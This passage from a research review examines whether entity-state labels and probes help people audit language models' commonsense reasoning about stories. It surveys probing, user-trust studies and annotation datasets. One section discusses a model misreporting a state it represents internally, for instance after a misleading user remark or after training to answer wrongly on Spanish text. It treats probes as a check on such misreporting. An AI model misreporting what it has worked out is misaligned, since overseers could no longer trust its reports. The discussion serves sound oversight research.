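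The researchers trained the probes on simple template sentences, then tested them on short stories and Spanish translations. They also put the instruction "Always answer the opposite" before each text. The table shows how often the model's answers to direct questions got all six facts right, and how often the probes' output did.

| Text | Answers | Probes | Answers after the instruction | Probes after the instruction |
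|---|---|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 100% | 97% | 7% | 98% |
| Short stories | 93% | 55% | 4% | 55% |
| Spanish stories | 40% | 26% | 6% | 24% |

The instruction made the model's answers far less accurate but barely affected the accuracy of the probes. This mismatch wasn't necessarily a fault in the model, which had been told to give wrong answers, but it shows that activations can contain the right facts when the output contradicts them.

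In another test, Feng and colleagues trained the model to answer wrongly whenever the text was in Spanish. None of its answers were then right, but the probes still recovered all six facts in 9% of texts and many of the individual facts in the others. On questions about people whose gender didn't fit the stereotype for their job, the probes were biased, though less than the answers. A bias can therefore affect both the facts a model represents and its answers, and comparing the two would not reveal an error they share.

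The method is still far from handling a table of household states. Nothing changes in these texts, every attribute comes from a fixed list, and when a text had three people, the similarity measure didn't clearly separate the second person from the third.

### Comparing a table of states with a probe

No published study appears to compare a sentence-by-sentence table of everyday states with probes on the same model. This comparison would be most useful when something might lead the model to misreport. Suppose a user says that Story B is obviously fine, and the model then labels the telephone "powered = true" after sentence 2. If a reliable probe read "powered = false" before the model wrote the label, the user's remark may have changed the report without changing the state the model represented internally. If the probe also read "true", the model may have misinterpreted "unplugged" or never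 worked out the state.

The inspector would have to choose carefully where to read the activations. If the model works out states only when it needs them, a probe at sentence 2 may find nothing. But just before the model writes the label, the activations also encode that label, so a probe there may agree with the table only because it detects the upcoming word.

Written steps can also come after the model has reached an answer. Zahedi and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B to reason step by step. On the deduction and state-tracking questions it answered correctly, its final answer was already the lens's top word before any reasoning 53% to 63% of the time, depending on the lens. A plausible wrong answer was the top word at most 5% of the time. On object-ordering puzzles, the right answer was readable beforehand only 5% to 7% of the time, so the model seems to have needed its written steps there.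 The researchers didn't edit the early answers, so we don't know whether the model used them.

A probe's mistakes will look like misreporting by the model. Suppose a model misreports the telephone's power in 1% of 10,000 stories, and a probe reads the internal state correctly 95% of the time. The probe will disagree with about 95 of the 100 misreported labels, but also with about 495 of the 9,900 accurately reported ones. About one in six of these disagreements will reflect an actual misreport.

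Probes often do worse than that on unfamiliar wording. In the study by Feng and colleagues, the probes' output contained at least one error for 45% of ordinary short stories, so it would have contradicted a fully correct table almost half the time. Overall accuracy can also hide these errors. When Tang and colleagues probed CodeLlama after each instruction, the probes were 88% accurate, but they found only 29% of the objects that were in a box, and only 13% of the objects they reported in a box were there. Most objects are absent from any given box, just as most of TRIP's attributes are irrelevant to any given sentence, so a probe can score well by rarely detecting anything.

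A more powerful probe may do the tracking itself. Liu (2026), in *Structured Decoding of World States from Language Model Representations*, read the locations of objects from the activations of Qwen2.5-7B after every sentence of short stories. A linear probe was right 42.0% of the time. A more elaborate decoder read who was holding each object and where each person was, carried this information from sentence to sentence, and applied a fixed rule:

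location of object = location of its holder, if someone is holding it; otherwise its previous location

This decoder was right 98.1% of the time on the same activations, but only 46.2% of the time without the links between sentences. The activations evidently contained enough about each event to reconstruct the story, but the decoder did much of that work itself. If it agreed with a table of states, that might only mean that the decoder and the model had both tracked the football correctly, each in its own way.

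Researchers also usually train probes on correct labels, not on what the model has inferred, which they can't observe directly. A probe might therefore learn to map "unplugged" to "powered = false" and output that even for a model that had misunderstood the word. The model's table would list "powered = true", and the inspector would wrongly conclude that the model had worked out the right state and misreported it.

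An inspector can reduce these risks by measuring how often the probe and the table disagree on similar stories that contain nothing likely to make the model misreport. If they disagree much more often after a misleading remark, the remark has probably affected the labels, although it may also have made the probe less accurate. The inspector can then edit the state that the probe reads and check whether the label or the answer changes as expected, which would show whether the model uses that state.

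## Do people catch more errors when they can see the intermediate steps?

State labels are of little use to an inspector who overlooks the one entry that matters, even if the labels are correct and the answer depends on them. Only experiments with people can show how often this happens, and in nearly all existing experiments people read free text rather than state labels.

These experiments measure four things. Suppose a system labels Ann's telephone "powered = true" after she unplugs it, then wrongly picks Story B. An inspector who notices that something is wrong has detected the error, and one who points to the label for sentence 2 has located it. An inspector who rejects this answer but accepts the system's right answers on other stories is relying on it appropriately. Inspectors may also report how much they trust the system, perhaps on a scale from 1 to 7. A display can raise trust without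 improving reliance. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (2026) describes trust as an attitude and reliance as a choice about what to do.

### Finding planted mistakes in school mathematics

Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, tested whether the way reasoning is displayed affects how well people check it. Each of 125 undergraduates saw ten worked solutions to school mathematics problems in one of four displays. Each solution had four to seven steps. The students judged whether each solution was correct and named the faulty step if it was not.

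| Display | Judged correctly | Faulty step found | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 73.5% | 66.1% | 64.7 seconds |
| Interactive text, one step at a time | 80.6% | 79.3% | 59.5 seconds |
| Interactive code | 82.5% | 80.1% | 60.1 seconds |
| Interactive graph | 85.6% | 85.2% | 57.9 seconds |

The first column is hard to interpret because nine of the ten solutions each student saw were faulty. A student who called every solution faulty would have scored 90%, more than any group averaged. The interactive displays may have helped students tell correct solutions from faulty ones, or may only have made students more suspicious. Because each student saw only one correct solution, the study provides little evidence about false alarms. Zhou and colleagues chose this ratio so that each student would see all nine kinds of planted error without getting tired.

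The second column is better evidence, since general suspicion doesn't tell a student which step is wrong. All three interactive displays beat plain text on this measure. The differences in time were small, and none of the comparisons between pairs of displays was statistically significant. (The paper prints an identical overall test result for judgement, location and time, which is probably a mistake.)

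It's less clear what produced the improvement. The interactive displays also summarised the problem, kept it in view and gave each variable its own colour. Interactive text had these additions without turning the reasoning into code or a graph, and it achieved more than half of the graph's gain on both measures. The three interactive displays did not differ significantly in how well students judged the solutions. Good layout may therefore matter more than formal structure, including in a table of labels.

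No group saw an answer without reasoning, so the study compares ways of showing steps but doesn't test whether showing steps is better than hiding them. Undergraduates can also solve these problems themselves, and some may have caught wrong solutions that way.

Current models often write far more than seven steps. Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) began *When the Chain Breaks* by surveying nine experienced users, who each reviewed a chain of thought containing errors. Several found it too long and repetitive, and four could not trace its conclusions back to their premises. Some checked claims using web searches or their own knowledge.

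Chen and colleagues then built ReasonDiag, a tool that divides the text into steps, works out which steps depend on which, and marks suspected errors in red. One user, a mathematics student, examined a 97-step calculation whose final answer the tool had marked as affected by an earlier error. She followed the red line back to a step where the model had borrowed from the thousands column without reducing the digit there.

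The tool's automatic checker found about 80% of the wrong steps in 13 annotated examples, but only about 31% of its flags were right, so a user has to dismiss roughly two false alarms for every real error. In interviews, 16 people rated the tool 6.25 out of 7 for helping them locate errors. These ratings show that people liked the tool, but the evaluation did not count how many errors they found with and without it. It therefore doesn't support the paper's statement that the tool works better than reading plain text.

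### When half the answers are right

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, included the answer-only group that the mathematics study lacked. They had five groups of 25 high-school graduates judge answers to Indian engineering entrance questions, which were too hard for most of them to solve. Each person saw eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement.

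The last column below is the difference between the first two. It would be zero if people accepted right and wrong answers equally often.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| The model's full chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| A summary of it | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
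| An argument that the answer is right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

In Palod and colleagues' study, people who saw the chain of thought accepted many more right answers than people who saw only the answer, and almost exactly as many wrong ones. Of the answers accepted, 41.9% were wrong in the chain-of-thought group, compared with 47.3% in the answer-only group. These figures don't support the paper's conclusion that chains of thought persuade people whether or not the answer is right. That conclusion fits the one-sided argument better, since it raised acceptance of wrong answers by about four points, though it raised acceptance of right answers by much more.

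Each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so even the seven-point advantage of seeing both sides could be due to chance. The study does suggest that seeing the steps helped people recognise right answers but did not help them with an auditor's main task, catching wrong ones.

People rated the one-sided argument helpful 83% of the time, more often than any other explanation. They accepted 87% of answers when they found the chain of thought helpful and 36% when they found it unhelpful. But they judged fewer answers correctly when they found it helpful (56%, compared with 67%). A developer who chose a display by asking users what they found helpful might therefore choose one that makes users worse at spotting errors.

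A larger experiment found that explanations did increase reliance on wrong answers. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult factual questions, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Everyone saw an answer from a language model, sometimes with an explanation, links to sources or both. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as the model.

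| Shown with the answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations raised agreement with wrong answers by about five points without sources and nine points with them. This agreement was already high because the researchers had deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong.

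Some explanations contradicted themselves. For example, one included the claim that more than two thirds of South America's population lives in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent. When an explanation for a wrong answer contained a contradiction, 69.7% of people agreed with the answer, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. Only three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, so those questions may have differed in other ways too.

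State labels should make contradictions easier for an inspector to see, but the labels for an implausible story contradict each other even when they are correct. A contradiction is therefore a sign of a possible error only if the system has classified the story as plausible.

The sources helped even though most people (189 of 308) never clicked a link. When the model was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had links but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. Still, a developer who publishes a table of labels can't assume that anyone will open it.

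### The step that isn't there

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) studied which kinds of error people notice. They showed each of 800 crowd workers one picture, a short description of a moral situation, and a model's reasoning about whether the behaviour was acceptable. Some of the reasoning was sound. In the rest, the researchers had removed a necessary step, added a contradiction or invented a detail. Participants first said whether the reasoning contained an error, then rated how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system.

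| Explanation | People who reported an error | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

About 60% of people missed the omissions. Since 15.5% reported an error when there was none, removing a step raised error reports by only about 24 percentage points, less than half the effect of a contradiction. Omissions also seem to be common. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 classify reasoning from six models that process images and text, omissions were the most frequent error for all six. The paper reports omissions in roughly 56% to 68% of the explanations, but it also mentions a judged error rate of 23%, so the higher figures may be shares of the errors rather than of all explanations.

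Some of the missed omissions may not have been mistakes by the reader. Park and colleagues acknowledge that participants may have considered the missing step too obvious to mention.

Confident wording made errors harder to catch. Across all the explanations, 50.4% of people reported an error when the text used words like "might" and "perhaps", 47.0% when the wording was neutral, and 40.5% when it used words like "definitely" and "clearly". Agreement and trust hardly changed. State labels such as "powered = false" have no tone, but they also don't show how unsure the system was, so a table of them might affect readers much as confident prose does.

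Reported trust correlated strongly with agreement (0.82). Among people who saw flawed reasoning, those who missed the flaw gave an average trust rating of 3.12, almost the same as for sound reasoning, while those who reported an error gave 1.99. Finding an error may lower trust, or people who dislike a verdict may look harder for errors. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

People may also give too little weight to information they know the AI lacks. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (2025), participants had a relevant piece of information and knew that the AI didn't have it. They agreed with the AI 77.3% of the time when they saw no reasoning and 81.7% of the time when they saw extensive reasoning, even though that reasoning could not have taken their information into account.

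Omissions are likely to be the hardest errors to find in a table of state labels too. If the system outputs "powered = true" after Ann unplugs the telephone, somebody can notice the wrong entry. But an output of "unknown" looks like almost every other entry in the table, and a program that looks for contradictions won't flag it. An attribute that the designers left out, such as ownership, has no entry to check.

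One advantage of a table over free text is that its designer can require a definite value for every attribute that matters to an event. For a ringing telephone, the system would have to enter "true" or "false" for power. If it had missed the effect of unplugging the phone, it might enter "true", and a reader would have a better chance of catching that wrong entry than an omission. But the designer has to know beforehand which attributes matter, and nobody appears to have tested whether readers catch more errors this way.

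### Do explanations help only if people can check the answer?

In *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that explanations often disappoint because they improve a person's decisions only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer. They measure success by complementary performance, which means that the person and the AI together do better than either would alone.

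Their main example is a maze. An AI states that there is a way through and draws the path, which a person can check in a moment even though finding one can take a long time. The person searches for a path themselves only if the AI's path fails, so the two together can do well even if the AI is often wrong. By contrast, when an AI labels a film review "positive" and highlights the phrases that influenced it most, the highlights may accurately show how it decided, but the reader still has to read the whole review to know whether the label is right.

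Fok and Weld reviewed 29 results from earlier experiments. They judged that the explanations allowed verification in five, and all five showed complementary performance. Only three of the other 24 did, and in those three people did just as well when they saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations after the results were known, and whether an explanation "allows verification" is partly a matter of opinion.

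State labels fit the theory well when a system classifies a story as impossible. To check this for Story B, an inspector needs to confirm only that the telephone loses power in sentence 2 and needs it in sentence 5. Verifying that Story A is plausible is much harder, because no small set of labels proves that a story contains no conflict. The maze has the same asymmetry, since a bad path doesn't prove that there is no way through. TRIP avoids this problem because exactly one story in each pair is implausible, so confirming a conflict in one shows that the other is plausible. This shortcut isn't available when a system classifies single stories.

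The theory also suggests that labels would add little on a story as short as Ann's. An explanation saves effort when an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Most people can see that an unplugged telephone won't ring, probably faster than they could read a table about it. Labels might help more in a forty-page report, or for someone reviewing thousands of stories.

One reply to Fok and Weld is that explanations can give people useful clues even when they don't let them verify an answer. In the study by Palod and colleagues, people who could not solve the problems still seemed to judge answers somewhat better when they saw reasoning, though the groups were small. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights punctuation whenever its answer is wrong, which would also help users without letting them verify anything. Fok and Weld accept part of this. They describe verification as a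 matter of degree, and they agree that an explanation can occasionally expose a fatal flaw, as when a system diagnoses lung cancer from a mark outside the lung. They think such cases are rare, because a wrong answer often comes with a plausible reason.

Another reply concerns what counts as over-reliance. Most studies, including the two above with right and wrong answers, count every acceptance of a wrong answer as a failure. Fok and Weld themselves object to this standard. If a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time, it makes sense for the person to accept the AI's answer, even when it turns out to be wrong. They prefer to ask whether the person went with whichever answer was more likely to be right, their own or the AI's. By that standard, some of what researchers call over-reliance is reasonable behaviour by people who can't tell which answers are wrong.

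The most important limit is that the authors apply their argument only to decisions about individual cases and explicitly exclude debugging and auditing. They consider faithfulness largely irrelevant to a single decision, but it still matters to a developer who has to predict how a system will behave on new stories. Labels could be useless to a person judging one story and still valuable to that developer.

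### The experiment nobody seems to have run

No published study appears to have had people use entity-state labels to check a system's answers about everyday stories. The nearest work on commonsense questions concerns free-text explanations. *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales* (2022) raised the problem that an explanation may give away the answer. If the question asks for a Spanish-speaking North American country with good coffee and the explanation mentions Mexico's coffee production, a reader can pick "Mexico" without reading the question. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (2023) found that machine-written explanations often did little to help people answer questions. Similarity to a gold explanation was a poor guide to usefulness, so labels with high verifiability scores may not help inspectors either.

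The closest work on labels uses images. In *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration*, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues (2025) gave people concept bottleneck models, which predict named features and compute an answer from them. In one study, 104 people, mostly university staff and students, played blackjack with advice from a model. Some saw only the advice. Others also saw labels such as the total value of their cards, and some of this second group could correct a label and see the advice change.

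With the more accurate of two models, players who saw only the advice made the right move 84.6% of the time, compared with 91.0% for those who also saw labels. With the less accurate model, the figures were 78.1% and 81.4%. The combined improvement was just statistically significant on a one-sided test (p = 0.042). Letting players correct the labels brought no further significant gain, and fewer than half of those players ever made a correction. The paper's abstract mentions no significant increase in accuracy, which fits the result for corrections but not for labels.

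The players did notice wrong labels. They kept making about two corrections per hand throughout the session when the model misread the cards, while corrections of other labels mostly became rarer as the players learned how the model worked. This is encouraging for state labels, but anybody can check a card total at a glance. Checking whether a telephone has power after a particular sentence usually takes a little more thought, and a table for a story has many more entries.

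In the other study, 12 dermatology specialists and trainees diagnosed skin conditions from photographs with the help of a model that diagnosed 70% of the images correctly. They agreed with the model 81.8% of the time on images where they changed no labels. On images where they changed labels, they had agreed with its first answer only 65.6% of the time. Furby and colleagues interpret this as a sign that correcting labels brings trust closer to the model's real accuracy. But the disagreement may have come first, because a doctor who already disagrees with the model has more reason to change its labels.

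A direct test of state labels would need at least four groups, all judging the same answers to the same stories:

| Group | Shown with the stories and the answer | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | Measures how well people do unaided |
| 2 | Free-text reasoning | Shows whether an explanation helps at all |
| 3 | State labels | Shows whether labels help more than text |
| 4 | State labels with planted errors | Shows whether people read the labels |

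The fourth group matters because people may find a table reassuring without reading it. If the fourth group accepts answers as often as the third, even when the label for the telephone's power is wrong, the table is not helping people check the answers. The planted errors should include both missing and wrong labels, and they should accompany both right and wrong answers. Otherwise people could learn that a bad label always means a bad answer.

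Half of the system's answers should be wrong, so that someone who accepts or rejects every answer scores 50%. The text and the labels should contain the same facts, or the comparison between groups 2 and 3 would partly measure how much information people had. The stories would also have to be much longer than TRIP's five sentences, because the first group might make almost no mistakes on stories that short, leaving the others almost no room to improve. Researchers would record separately whether people rejected the answer, which label they blamed, how long they took and how much they trusted the system.

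The study would need about 385 independent judgements of wrong answers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 50% to 60% in the share of wrong answers that people reject. That is nearly four times as many as each group made in the study by Palod and colleagues. Several judgements from the same person also count for less than the same number from different people.

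## Does the approach work where no agreed list of states exists?

TRIP's labels are easy to check partly because there is little to dispute in its stories. Storks and colleagues kept to simple stories about concrete household actions because common sense varies with region and culture. They chose the 20 attributes partly to fit the conflicts in those stories. Almost anyone who reads that Ann unplugged the telephone will agree that it lost power. But a lot of everyday reasoning is about what people want, expect or resent, and these states are harder to list and agree on.

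### A guest who leaves early

Suppose Priya invites Tom to dinner. Tom arrives at seven, and Priya puts a roast in the oven. Tom goes home at half past seven. The next day, Priya tells a friend that Tom was the perfect guest.

Most readers would find the last sentence odd. TRIP's attributes could record that Tom moved and that the roast got hot, but neither explains what is odd. An explanation would need labels more like these:

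| Label after Tom leaves | Likely value | Why annotators might differ |
|---|---|---|
| Priya: expected Tom to stay for the meal | true | They probably wouldn't, because of the roast |
| Priya: knows why Tom left | unknown | Some would assume that Tom gave a reason |
| Tom: has been rude | true | It depends on local custom and on how close they are |
| Priya: offended | true | She might be worried about Tom instead, or relieved |

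An annotator can choose "unknown" for the last two labels without making a mistake, but the labels then no longer conflict with Priya's praise, so a system that looks for contradictions would find none. Adding a sentence in which Tom's babysitter phones could change all of the last three labels.

Rashkin, Bosselut and colleagues (2018), in *Modeling Naive Psychology of Characters in Simple Commonsense Stories*, measured how well crowd workers agreed on labels of this kind. The workers used categories from psychology to label the motives and emotional reactions of story characters. Across a list of 19 motives, such as food and rest, two workers agreed 91% of the time on whether a motive applied. But most motives don't apply to most sentences, so two workers would often agree by chance. After a correction for chance similar to Cohen's kappa, agreement was only about 0.24 for motives and about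 0.32 for emotions, compared with 0.79 for TRIP's state labels.

Rashkin and colleagues point out that this measure is harsh because it penalizes confusing joy with trust as much as confusing joy with anger. Most disagreements about motives involved closely related ones. But merging the 19 motives into five broad groups raised agreement only to about 0.30, so fine distinctions explain only part of the disagreement.

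### Three ways to name a state

*Tracking State Changes in Procedural Text* (Dalvi Mishra, Huang and colleagues, 2018) presents ProPara, a dataset of paragraphs about scientific processes, with labels that record only whether each thing exists and where it is. In a paragraph on photosynthesis, water starts in the soil, moves to the roots and then to the leaf, and stops existing when it combines with light and carbon dioxide. Sugar comes into existence in the leaf, but the text never states where this happens, so a system has to infer it from where the ingredients are. The labels can't record that anything got warmer or changed colour. Even with labels this limited, average agreement between pairs of workers on the locations was only 0.67.

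*A Dataset for Tracking Entities in Open Domain Procedural Text* (Tandon, Sakaguchi and colleagues, 2020) introduces OpenPI, a dataset in which annotators described changes in their own words. They worked through how-to articles from WikiHow and, for each step, named an entity, an attribute, and its value before and after. In an article on rubbing car windows with a potato to keep them free of fog, for example, cutting the potato changes its shape from whole to half and the knife from clean to dirty.

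OpenPI shows how much a fixed list can miss. The attributes in ProPara and a similar dataset of recipes covered only about 40% of the changes that people described. Tandon and colleagues offered annotators a list of 51 common attributes, but about 20% of the changes fell outside it. For those, annotators came up with 577 attributes of their own, such as saltiness and tightness. About 40% of the entities, such as the knife and cutting board in a recipe, never appeared in the text.

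Some of the extra coverage was spurious. Wu, Li and Ji (2023), in *OpenPI-C*, judged that about 32% of OpenPI's state changes could not be reliably inferred from the text. For example, in an article on improving your aim, a step about keeping the hand steady is labeled with the lungs going from full to empty. Some of the unreliable labels may have come from pictures of the steps, which half the annotators saw but the models did not. After Wu and colleagues removed these labels and unsuitable articles, about 17,000 of nearly 30,000 state changes remained. On 50 test articles, the same model produced 749 unsupported changes when trained on the original data and 393 when trained on the cleaned data.

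Free wording is also hard to score. In one case the gold label was that a boat's stability went from rocking to steadied, and the model wrote that the craft's stability went from wobbling to steady. A script that requires identical words would mark the prediction wrong. The same GPT-2 model scored 4.3 out of 100 on OpenPI when wording had to match exactly, and 16.1 or 32.4 on two measures that give credit for partial overlap. The original scoring also let several predictions match one gold label, so a model could raise its score by repeating itself. Wu and colleagues fixed this by grouping near-duplicates before matching them.

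In *PASTA*, Ghosh, Koupaee and colleagues (2022) collected whole sentences about the people and objects in five-sentence stories. In one story, a soda spills in a car, and the annotator inferred that the lid was loose. The annotator then wrote the opposite, that the lid was tight, and changed the story just enough to make that true. Sentences can also express habits and feelings, for instance that the owner likes to keep the car clean.

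People are good at judging such sentences. Ghosh and colleagues showed workers a story and a proposed state, and asked how likely it was that the state followed from the story. The majority verdict of three workers was right 96.9% of the time, compared with 89.1% for the best model tested, a version of RoBERTa. But the false states were deliberate opposites of true ones, and subtler errors would probably be harder to catch. The dataset also can't show whether a list of states is complete, because annotators wrote down whichever state stood out to them. So a system that never mentions the loose lid has not necessarily made a mistake. Software can't easily replace the human judges, since the best automatic measure had a correlation of only 0.27 with human judgements of states written by a model.

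The table compares these datasets with TRIP.

| Dataset | What a label can record | Size | Annotation effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRIP | 20 physical attributes | About 36,600 labels, 2,147 stories | One person by hand, or classifiers and then a person |
| ProPara | Existence and location | 81,345 labels, 488 paragraphs | Two experts, then five crowd workers per paragraph |
| Rashkin and colleagues | Motives and emotions | About 300,000 labels, 15,000 stories | About $4 a story with categories, $1 with free text only |
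| OpenPI | Any attribute of any entity | 29,928 changes, 810 articles | About $3.60 an article, with three workers checking each change |
| PASTA | Any state of a person or object | 10,743 states, 5,028 stories | $0.35 a task, after experts had screened the workers |

Rashkin and colleagues found free text much cheaper to collect than categories, partly because they used fewer workers for it. But free text takes more work later, each time someone has to judge a system's output. PASTA's low price is also a little misleading, because only 28 of the first 136 workers met the experts' standard for accuracy and amount of work.

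### Getting by with fewer labels

Some labels can be filled in without an annotator. In ProPara, once an expert had marked the step that creates the sugar, every earlier entry for sugar automatically became "does not exist". One of the models that Dalvi Mishra and colleagues built also fills gaps by assuming that a thing stays where it is until the text indicates otherwise. That assumption is more sensible for a physical object, such as a rock, than for a mental state, such as a host's mood.

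Li, Nye and Andreas (2023), in *Language Modeling with Latent Situations*, had a model infer most of the labels itself. Their method, SituationSupervision, starts from a few examples for which people have written out the states as sentences. For every other example, it has a piece of text, T, and the text that came next, T′. It looks for a description of the situation, S, that fits both:

Ŝ ≈ argmax p(S | T) · p(T′ | S)

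The first probability measures how well the description follows from the earlier text, and the second measures how well it predicts what came next. Suppose T is "Ann unplugged the telephone", and T′ is a sentence in which the telephone rings, followed by the verdict "Not OK". The model might give "The telephone is on the table" a probability of 0.30 and "The telephone has no power" a probability of 0.20. If T′ has a probability of 0.10 given the table and 0.60 given the lack of power (invented numbers), the products are 0.03 and 0.12. The method keeps the description about power, even though its first probability was lower.

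Li and colleagues fine-tuned BART with an extra component that predicted the states from the model's internal representation of the text. They alternated between inferring missing states and training on them. They also put the states in GPT-3's prompt, and the model listed known facts before it evaluated the next sentence.

The table gives results on TRIP and the text-based game TextWorld. The TRIP score is the share of stories in which the model correctly judged every sentence as acceptable or not, so it isn't comparable with the usual TRIP accuracy. The TextWorld score is the share of proposed actions that were possible in the game.

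| Model and state annotations | TRIP | TextWorld |
|---|---|---|
| BART, none | 36.5% | 79.4% |
| BART, 500 of 1,000 examples | 43.6% | 80.5% |
| BART, 500 plus inferred states | 43.6% | 83.4% |
| BART, all 1,000 | 43.0% | 81.5% |
| GPT-3, none | 59.5% | 67.4% |
| GPT-3, 20 sentences (TRIP) or 12 (TextWorld) | 58.2% | 68.5% |
| GPT-3, the same plus inferred states | 67.1% | 75.6% |
| GPT-3, all 80 sentences (TRIP) or 25 (TextWorld) | 70.7% | 73.9% |

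For BART on TRIP, annotating half the examples with states helped, but inferring or annotating states for the rest added nothing. On TextWorld, the 500 annotations and the inferred states together helped about as much as 9,000 extra examples without states, although the margins of error are large. For GPT-3, annotating 20 TRIP sentences, taken from only four stories, had no effect on its own, but accuracy rose by almost nine points when the model also inferred states for the other 60 sentences in the prompt. Li and colleagues ran each GPT-3 test only once, so small differences mean little.

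Much of GPT-3's gain came from writing states. It reached 65.8% on TRIP when it wrote the most likely description from T alone, without using T′ to choose. Using limited prompt space for states also helped more than using it for extra stories. GPT-3 scored 70.7% with a prompt of 80 annotated sentences and 60.5% with an equally long prompt of 229 plain sentences.

The choice of states also mattered. With 12 stories in the prompt, converting TRIP's own labels into sentences raised GPT-3's accuracy from 59.3% to 62.8%, while facts that Li and colleagues wrote themselves raised it to 68.1%. They included only facts that were known at that point in the story and likely to matter next. For example, after Tom packs his gloves and checks in his suitcase at the airport, they added that Tom does not have his gloves. TRIP's labels can record only that the gloves went into a container and that things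 moved. But Li and colleagues wrote their facts using the plausible next sentence as a guide, which a designer working on new stories would not have.

The method has two drawbacks for an auditor. First, it selects states for their usefulness, and Li and colleagues measured whether the states improved the model's output, not whether they were true. On TRIP, T′ includes the verdict, so a description could score well just by hinting that something is wrong. Second, after training, the fine-tuned version discards the component that predicts states, so the auditor gets a better model but no labels to check. The GPT-3 version does show its states, but it can still draw on the story when it produces its verdict.

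### From states to likely events

TRIP's stories are either possible or impossible, but a state often only makes an event more or less likely. Whether a pan is hot, for instance, affects how likely somebody is to get burned by touching it. In *Causal Reasoning About Entities and Events in Procedural Texts*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2023) connected predictions about states with predictions about events and tested this kind of reasoning on their benchmark, CREPE. When they wrote the causal links between entities and events into code-like prompts as intermediate steps, the F1 score rose to 0.67.

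This suits the dinner story better than a search for contradictions does. If Priya is offended, she is less likely to send another invitation, but she still might. An inspector could check the label and the causal link separately. For example, they might accept that she is offended but doubt that she would hold a grudge.

*Causal Graph based Event Reasoning using Semantic Relation Experts* (2025) takes a related approach, in which a model must justify how likely an event is by citing its causal relations to other events in the text. This approach was competitive with the best existing systems at forecasting events, without any training on that task. A causal graph needs no agreed list of attributes, but someone still has to judge whether each link is correct.

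### Checking a task from a picture

Nobody can list in advance every state that might matter to a recipe or a repair. Storks therefore let the model choose the questions in the part of the 2024 thesis that applied TRIP's three scores to video frames. *Transparent and Coherent Procedural Mistake Detection* (Storks, Bar-Yossef and colleagues, 2024) developed this approach into a separate benchmark.

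The model receives an instruction, such as to put the cut cherry tomatoes in a bowl, and one frame from a video filmed by the person doing the task. It generates up to ten yes-or-no questions and answers each from the picture, or writes "unsure" if it is less than 60% confident. After each answer, it judges whether the person has carried out the instruction.

The benchmark has no gold questions, because different questions can do the same job. "Are all the tomatoes in the bowl?" covers as much as asking whether there are tomatoes in the bowl and whether there are any outside it. Storks and colleagues instead used a separate language model, trained to judge whether one text follows from another. It estimates the probability that the person succeeded from the questions and answers alone. They built two scores from this estimate:

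relevance = |p(success if the answer is no) − p(success if the answer is yes)|

informativeness = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p·log₂(p) − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p)

H is the entropy of the estimate, which is highest when success and failure are equally likely. Suppose we ask whether there are tomatoes in the bowl, and the estimated probability of success is 0.70 after a "yes" and 0.05 after a "no" (invented numbers). The question's relevance is 0.65. A "no" has an informativeness of 0.71, since it makes failure almost certain. A "yes" has only 0.12, because some tomatoes may still be on the chopping board. A question about whether the bowl is blue would have a relevance close to zero.

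Choosing questions by these scores raised the accuracy of one open model, LLaVA, from 60.7% to 67.8% when it could also draw on questions modelled on human-written examples. Guessing would score 50%. The average relevance of LLaVA's questions rose from 40.3% to 75.5%. The same changes raised the relevance of Llama 3's questions from 16.5% to 52.5%, but its accuracy only from 61.0% to 61.7%. When Storks and colleagues trained LLaVA to ask relevant questions, relevance reached 95.0%, but accuracy was at most 64.2%. They suspect that the most relevant questions were too complicated to answer, such as one that combined soil, a seedling, a trowel and a hand.

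People scored only 72.0% on a sample of the same task, even by majority vote, so the gold answers are open to dispute. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones appear to have no published results on this benchmark.

The informativeness score also doesn't test whether an answer is true of the picture. In the evaluation, it becomes negative when the evidence supports the wrong verdict, but a false answer that happens to support the right verdict scores well. For example, if the person has left half the tomatoes on the board, a model's false answer that the bowl is empty counts as good evidence. The model also receives the picture when it gives its verdict, so the verdict may not depend on its questions and answers.

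In a live setting, the questions take several seconds, so Storks and colleagues expect a system to use them once, at the end of a step. They also suggest the system could ask the user about things a camera can't show reliably, such as whether a spoonful was a tablespoon or a teaspoon.

### Fixed list or free wording?

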